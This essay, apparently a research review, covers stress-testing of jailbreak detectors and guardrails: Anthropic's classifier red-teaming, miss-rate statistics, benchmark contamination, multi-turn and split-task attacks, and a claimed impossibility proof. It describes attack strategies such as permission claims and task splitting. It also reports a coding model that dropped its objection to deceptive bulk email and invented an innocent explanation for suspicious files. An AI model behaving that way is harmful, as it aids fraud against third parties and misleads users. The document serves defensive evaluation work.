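Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. Participants tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a successful strategy. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model, and none answered more than five with the same level of detail as that model.

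The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it unusable as a product. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence of what a practical detector could do.

The most successful testers mainly reworded questions until they seemed harmless, or obtained very long answers that scored points for their length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that these testers had exploited the grading more than the detectors. Only four reports included an answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the reply detector had flagged the answer. Retraining the detector would not have fixed this fault, and testing the detector in isolation would not have revealed it.

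The researchers then built a cheaper version with a narrower task, blocking chemical-weapons information. They greatly expanded the list of permitted content, generated more varied training data and used a smaller language model. They also chose the thresholds for the prompt and reply detectors together, since a false alarm from either one blocks the user. Among all pairs of thresholds, they picked the pair that caught the most attacks while staying within three limits:

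- at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives on ordinary conversations with several turns
- at most 5% false positives on ordinary single questions
- at most 5 percentage points more false positives on OR-Bench

This version blocked more than 95% of the attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for Claude's refusal training alone. The test used 5,681 attempts built from methods that the researchers had kept out of the detectors' training data. Refusals on live traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and the detectors added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry, so people with legitimate questions on the subject were affected most.

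Sharma and colleagues did not put this cheaper version through the human red teaming they had used on the prototype. A week-long public challenge in February 2025 gave outsiders another chance to attack Anthropic's defences. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with Claude, and one team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. In May 2025, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company moved its invited testers on to the detectors guarding a new model, Claude Opus 4, and began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on public platforms.

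### What the successor changed

Cunningham and colleagues describe two general weaknesses that later tests exposed in the separate prompt and reply detectors. Testers could scatter a harmful request among harmless-looking parts so that the prompt detector missed it. They could also get the model to answer in a form that looked harmless without the prompt, which the reply detector did not receive.

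More training examples can only partly solve the second problem. If the same reply could appear in a harmless or a harmful conversation, a detector that reads only the reply has to treat both alike. The exchange classifier avoids this by reading both the prompt and the reply. It needed no new training method, since the existing prompt detector also worked well on complete exchanges.

These attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker by lowering its accuracy. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this type. The large gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that people could find others that lower accuracy less.

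As with all streaming detectors, the labels used to train the probe for the final system's cascade describe a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge it token by token. If a harmful and a harmless exchange begin with the same words, ordinary training therefore pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for that opening, even though nothing in it is harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues solved this by weighting the loss at each token in proportion to exp(z), where z is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens. If two positions in an exchange score −3 and 3, they receive 0.2% and 99.8% of their combined weight. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, even when the exchange later becomes harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages it. Averaging over 16 tokens also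 prevents a single odd word from triggering a block.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 attack exchanges from people whose attempts they had not used in training. This is stricter than holding out individual texts, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other, as the Redwood contractors' did. When the probe used activations from every layer of the model, about 1.4% of these attacks obtained a harmful answer without being flagged. Combining the probe with a separate detector lowered this rate further. The probe and the detector made less similar mistakes than two separate detectors did. However, the researchers chose the weights for the two scores using the same exchanges they used for testing, which makes the combined result look slightly better than it should.

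The next table compares four systems that human testers attacked. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost, relative to separate detectors | Serious vulnerabilities | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply detectors | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
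| One detector for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Small detector, then a larger one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger detector | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is very large and well supported, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability. If it had been as vulnerable as the separate detectors, they would have found an average of 3.7 in the same number of queries. Even then, assuming that discoveries are independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement over the system in the third row could easily be due to chance.

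Some conditions also changed between tests, including the questions, the payments to testers and the version of Claude being protected. The paid testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the system in the third row, but experts outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

All four systems have low refusal rates. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their version of the separate detectors refused only 0.073%. Most of the reduction therefore came before they redesigned the system. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two in the middle of the table.

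Measuring rates this low takes a lot of traffic. At a rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 conversations, the size used in 2025, would contain only two or three refusals. To estimate the rate to within a fifth of its value, a developer would need about 100 refusals, or roughly 200,000 conversations. Anthropic measured its final system on a month of live traffic without letting it block anything, which provides a large sample and doesn't inconvenience users if the new version is too strict.

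An average over all traffic can still hide a problem for a small group of users. Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors at thresholds that gave them all the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate detectors did. A developer whose users include many chemists or biologists would need a separate limit for their questions.

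## What a passed stress test does not show

When a stress test finds no mistakes, a larger or different test might still find some. How much the result proves depends on how many inputs the tester used and, even more, on how the tester chose them.

### The limits of a sample

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 harmful prompts at random from a service's traffic, and a prompt detector flags all of them. If the detector's true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below that. After n such tests without a miss, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/n. The same calculation works for a reply detector.

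To show that a detector misses fewer than one in a million harmful prompts, a tester would need about 3 million harmful prompts. If 0.1% of the service's prompts are harmful, finding that many would mean searching through 3 billion. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If the detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless prompts, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean nearly 1,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives a million prompts a day.

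The limit holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the sample, and a random sample is hard to draw. Testers often use a detector to find harmful prompts in traffic, so the prompts it misses never enter the sample. Altered versions of the same prompt also provide less information than an equal number of unrelated prompts. If the 3,000 prompts are 30 rewordings each of 100 requests, and the detector treats all rewordings of a request alike, the test amounts to 100 independent trials and the limit rises to 3%. If a generator wrote the prompts, the limit applies only to that generator's output, and a larger sample will not reveal weaknesses to attacks that the generator cannot write.

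### Repeated tries

An attacker needs only one success. If a detector has a recall of 99% and an attacker makes 100 independent tries, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table gives this chance for other values.

| Recall per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

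Cutting the miss rate to a tenth means that an attacker needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success.

However, real tries are not independent. Suppose the detector always misses 1% of requests and always catches the other 99%, whatever the wording. Its recall is still 99%, but 100 rewordings of a randomly chosen request have only a 1% chance of success. Dependence can also help the attacker. If one framing gets every request past the detector, a person who learns of it needs only one try. The recall figure is the same in all these cases, so a tester has to measure success over repeated tries directly.

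The operator can also ban accounts, for example after five flagged prompts. An attacker with a 1% chance per try would then have a 4.9% chance of getting something through before being banned, and would need 20 accounts to make 100 tries. This makes attacks harder, but it could also get harmless users banned. With a false positive rate of 1%, a harmless user collects five flags after 500 prompts on average, so the operator would need to review accounts before banning them or count only recent flags. Bans also can't stop an attacker from downloading an open-weight detector and practising on a private copy.

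The 63% figure also holds only if the attacker learns nothing from failed tries. Fomin notes in a review of earlier work that researchers in 2025 got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one, and that they argued tests on fixed attacks overstate robustness. DARWIN-Guard missed 26% of a fixed set of held-out attacks, so an attacker who adapts to it would probably succeed more often.

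### A large drop on new prompts

A detector can also do well on a test because some of the test examples, or close copies of them, were in its training data. Such a test set is called contaminated. This can happen because most public test sets are available online, and developers often train on whatever they can collect.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) looked for signs of this in ten open-weight guard models, tested as prompt detectors. The 1,445 prompts spanned 21 attack categories. Public collections supplied 1,300 of them, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones.

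The two parts of the test are hard to compare because they contain different shares of harmless text. Young's counts imply that the public part had 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless conversations, while the new part had 135 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones. A detector that flags very little would classify many of the public prompts correctly but few of the new ones, even if none of the prompts had been in its training data.

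Young does not report recall separately for the two parts, but his overall figures for harmful and harmless prompts allow an estimate. The last two columns below give the estimates as ranges because the number of correct verdicts on the 10 new harmless prompts is unknown.

| Detector | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
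| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its recall was about the same on both parts. Nearly all of the fall comes from the harmless conversations, which it almost always let through. Qwen3Guard's fall reflects worse detection, since its recall dropped from about 90% to about a third. That drop is too large to be sampling error, since the margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 percentage points.

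A detector's performance on new prompts is a better guide to its quality than how little its accuracy falls on them, which is the main measure Young recommends. Young names Granite Guardian 3.2 5B as the best by that measure, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either part and wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones. Even a detector that guessed at random would do well by that measure, because its accuracy would not fall. Performance on new prompts is a good guide only if the test includes enough new harmless prompts to count false alarms. Young's new set has only ten, which is far too few, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 93% on it.

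### Whether contamination explains it

The content of the new prompts may also explain Qwen3Guard's result. More than half present a request as academic research or company business, and Young wrote them in styles he expected to succeed. Many of the printed examples are arguably harmless. One asks which household chemicals people should never mix, another asks for a refund after the deadline because of a death in the family, and a third asks how a company could detect and limit a disinformation campaign.

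The annotators agreed closely on the labels (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.89), which shows that they applied the same policy. But a detector with a different policy could let these prompts through without making a mistake. Qwen3Guard can also label a borderline request "controversial", but Young mentions only its "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts when describing the scoring. If the program counted "controversial" as a failure to flag, some of the misses could come from the scoring.

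Young accepts that the study cannot prove contamination, because unfamiliar kinds of text or overfitting to a style of prompt could have the same effect. Fomin's experiments show that unfamiliar text alone can cause a sizeable drop. He trained the probes himself, so he knew which collections they had seen. Across four language models, the area under the curve was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher in ordinary tests than when he left whole collections out of training. Accuracy on single collections fell by 1 to 25 points. These gaps are smaller than Qwen3Guard's, but they come from existing collections rather than from prompts written to be difficult.

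A developer that knows its own training data can measure contamination more directly. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a detector for prompt injection and other attacks, reports that one category of the S-Eval test set was contaminated. The detector's recall was 0.996 on that category, 0.806 on the full set, and 0.784 on the 9,000 prompts that remained after the category was removed. Contamination therefore had little effect on the overall score, mainly because the category was a small part of the test. The drop from 0.806 to 0.784 may overstate the effect, because the removed prompts were all of one kind and could have been easy anyway.

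The developers learned almost nothing from the same check on their Russian test set, where the detector missed only four attacks and removing suspect prompts changed recall by less than 0.001. They still advise against treating the recall of 0.999 on this set as evidence of how the detector handles new attacks, because the detector had seen part of the set in training.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports the most extreme case, in which a detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data but an F1 of zero on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors. *GuardNet* attributes the gap to memorisation. However, protectai-v2 is designed to catch prompt injection, while JBB-Behaviors mostly tests whether a detector recognises plainly worded harmful requests. A detector could be good at the first task and fail completely at the second without having memorised anything.

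A cleaner test would use two sets of new prompts, one in the style of the public prompts and one in a different style. If recall falls on the first set, the detector has probably memorised particular prompts. If it falls only on the second, the detector has trouble with unfamiliar styles. Either result would be a reason for caution. A secret test set solves the first problem for the tester, but the second requires more varied training data.

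### The test setup

Some of the failures Young found have little to do with which prompts are harmful. Two guard models, Nemotron Safety 8B and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, sometimes answered the user instead of giving a verdict. An automated check found this in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses, respectively, although Young confirmed only a sample by hand. In one example, a model wrote a fake news article when it should have judged the request for one.

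Whether an unreadable verdict is dangerous depends on the surrounding software. A program that blocks only on "unsafe" lets the harmful request through, while one that also blocks on unreadable verdicts shows the user a refusal. Testing the detector alone does not show which will happen in the finished product.

Results can also depend on the instructions given with the prompt. Young tried seven instruction templates on five of the models. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point. The template is therefore unlikely to explain why Qwen3Guard did worse on the new prompts, but a developer who uses ShieldGemma 2B with different instructions from the tester's could get very different results.

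### What real attackers wrote

Stress tests with generated attacks are most useful if real attackers send something similar. Little public evidence shows whether they do, because operators rarely publish their users' prompts. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 report by Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, covers prompts from people who were building malicious software, running scams or looking for security flaws.

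AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save a record of the user's prompts on the machine where they run. Talos studied logs that attackers had accidentally exposed online, a researcher from the group told Axios (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026). Most often, people claimed that they owned the equipment, had permission to test it or were taking part in a security competition, and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

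Such claims could work even after a model had objected. One person was sending bulk email to addresses that seemed to belong to other companies' customers. The model warned that the messages were misleading, but withdrew its objection after the person claimed the addresses belonged to former users of his own service. It also made up an innocent explanation for the file names that suggested otherwise.

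The logs are not a representative sample of attacks, because they come from people careless enough to leave them exposed. Most come from coding tools, so they provide little evidence about requests for other kinds of harmful information. Talos does not report how many logs it collected or what share of requests the models refused. Attackers have no reason to use a complicated method while a simple claim works, so the logs do not show what attackers would try against a stricter system.

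The Talos results are also mainly evidence about the models' own refusals. Talos uses "guardrails" to mean all of a service's protections, including both the model's training and any detectors around it, so the report gives no miss rate for detectors that check prompts or replies. The report still gives testers a reason to include requests that simply claim permission, alongside the disguised, reworded and encoded requests that fill most test sets.

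These claims are difficult to label. Talos also found the logs of an apparently legitimate researcher, who had listed the systems he was allowed to test and recorded more than 40 security flaws for a company's reward programme. An attacker could send the same text. The researcher's request would be acceptable and the attacker's harmful, so a detector that reads only the text must be wrong about one of them, even after adversarial training. The operator would need information from outside the conversation, such as proof of identity or confirmation from the company that owns the systems. In some of the logs, the model asked for evidence of permission before continuing.

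Even perfect detection on one service would not stop every attack. When one model refused to look for flaws in a third-party app that runs inside the messaging service Telegram, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which completed the work. Some attackers also appeared to be using accounts stolen from companies, according to Axios. Banning a stolen account would cut off its legitimate owner, and the attacker could move to another account.

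### Conversations with several turns

Most of the test sets described so far contain single messages. In a real conversation, an attacker can change the request after a refusal, or start with something acceptable and work towards the harmful part.

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, measured how much this matters for 15 closed language models. The Cisco researchers gave each model 2,006 single prompts and made a total of 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt. The models had no separate detectors or content filters, so the results concern only the models' own refusals. The table shows attack success rates for six of the 15.

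| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded nine times as often in conversations as on single prompts, where it had looked almost as robust as Claude Opus 4.5. Cisco had found that attacks on eight open-weight models also succeeded two to ten times as often in conversations, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations. Nova 2 Lite had one of the higher attack success rates on single prompts and the lowest of all 15 models in conversations, so a tester cannot estimate one rate by multiplying the other by a fixed factor.

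The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiple turns, because the single prompts and the conversations used different attacks. Cisco also deliberately included difficult prompts, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. Conley and Chang relied on success labels from an earlier stage of Cisco's testing and did not recheck them, and errors by judge models can distort such counts considerably. The large differences between models are therefore more informative than the exact rates. Turning on reasoning halved the success rate in conversations with Grok, which shows that a test covers only the settings used in it.

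If a detector receives only the latest message in a conversation, it may get a request to "continue with the next part" with nothing to indicate what that part is. The developer can give it the whole conversation, but then has to test it on whole conversations too, because good results on single messages don't show that it can connect information across several.

### Harm divided among harmless requests

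An attacker can also split a task into parts that are each acceptable alone. Talos found people doing this across separate sessions and files. The clearest example was a hacking toolkit called Hephaestus, which assigned the stages of an attack to more than a dozen AI agents. No agent received the full objective, and the instructions used neutral wording. Talos found successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia, and little or no sign that any safeguard had intervened.

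A detector that checks messages one at a time cannot solve this problem. If the correct label for each part is "harmless", the detector is right to let them all through, and the attacker would still get everything needed even if the detector's recall were 100%. Retraining it to flag the parts would create false alarms for everyone who asks the same questions for other reasons.

A combination of questions can be more revealing than any one of them. Suppose a service has a million harmless users, and each of four questions is asked by 1% of them. Flagging any one question would catch 10,000 of them. If people chose the questions independently, the expected number of harmless users who asked all four would be only 0.01, so asking all four would be strong evidence of a particular purpose. In practice, people choose questions according to their work and interests. If 200 security professionals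 ask all four for their work, and 5 attackers also ask all four, a detector that flags the combination will be right about only 5 of the 205 users it flags.

A detector can recognise an attack split into parts only if it has access to every part. Anthropic's exchange classifier would need records from other sessions to recognise a task spread over several days, and even those would not be enough if the attacker used several accounts or different companies' models. A stress test of prompts or replies therefore does not cover this kind of attack unless it also includes the system that links them.

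### A proof about fixed guardrails

These examples all concern particular detectors or models. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Apostol Vassilev (2025) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) claims more generally that every finite set of guardrails has some prompt that will defeat it. The article, which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026, covers both systems that check prompts and systems that check replies.

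The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. It has three premises. First, every decision by an AI system is a computation. Second, a checker accepts only true statements whose proofs it can verify. Third, any worthwhile policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt produces a longer forbidden prompt.

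The proof then goes as follows:

1. Choose a large number n. There are only finitely many computer programs of at most n bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since infinitely many prompts are forbidden, some of them can be produced only by programs longer than n bits.
2. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. It stops when the checker accepts a proof that a certain prompt requires a program longer than n bits, and outputs that prompt.
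3. This search program is short, because only the number n changes and storing it takes about log₂ n bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits and n is 1,000,000, the total is about 10,020 bits.
4. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would have produced a prompt that requires more than 1,000,000. That is a contradiction, so the checker can never accept such a proof, even though the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

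The checker therefore cannot verify some true statements about forbidden prompts. Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the proof. The unverifiable statements are about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt. A detector can recognise a prompt as harmful without knowing that length, and it doesn't have to prove anything before flagging the prompt.

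A detector that flags every prompt is a simple counterexample. It is a finite rule and it catches every harmful prompt, but it would be useless because it also flags every harmless one. A convincing impossibility result would therefore have to account for false alarms and show that any detector that lets enough harmless text through must also let some harmful text through.

Real systems also limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev offers a second version of the theorem for this case, with the same kind of statement about program length. In principle, a table with the correct label for every possible prompt would make no mistakes. The table would be too large to build, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 prompts of 100 tokens, but that is a practical obstacle rather than a logical limit on what rules can do.

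The conclusion may still be true. Vassilev also argues informally that language is ambiguous enough for people to hide an intention in countless ways, and that a limited set of rules cannot anticipate them all. The experiments with detectors support this better than the proof does, since people have found mistakes in nearly every detector they have seriously attacked.

### The cost of finding an attack

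Even if every useful detector can be defeated by some prompt, finding that prompt might take ten minutes of rewording for one detector and ten years of expert work for another. Vassilev's theorem would apply equally to both. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof gives attackers no method for finding such prompts, and argues that updating a policy with newly discovered attacks can make attackers' work harder.

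In its announcement of the article, NIST therefore recommends that operators keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Vassilev describes the goal as making new attacks require more resources to find than attackers have. By this standard, a stress test should report how much time, money or computation each successful attack took, as the Redwood researchers did when they timed their contractors.

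Such estimates are uncertain when successes are rare. Testers of Anthropic's final system found one serious vulnerability in about 1,736 hours. If discoveries occur independently at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the average time per discovery runs from about 310 to 69,000 hours. At a hypothetical $50 an hour, the average discovery would cost between about $16,000 and $3.4 million. Many criminal groups could afford the lower amount, but very few could afford the higher one.

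The average effort per attack can also be much lower than the effort needed to find a working method, because whoever finds one can share it or reuse it until the operator notices. Vassilev warns that attackers often use a weakness found in one company's system to attack others with the same flaw. The average effort therefore depends partly on how quickly the operator detects a successful attack and fixes the weakness, which a test before release cannot measure.
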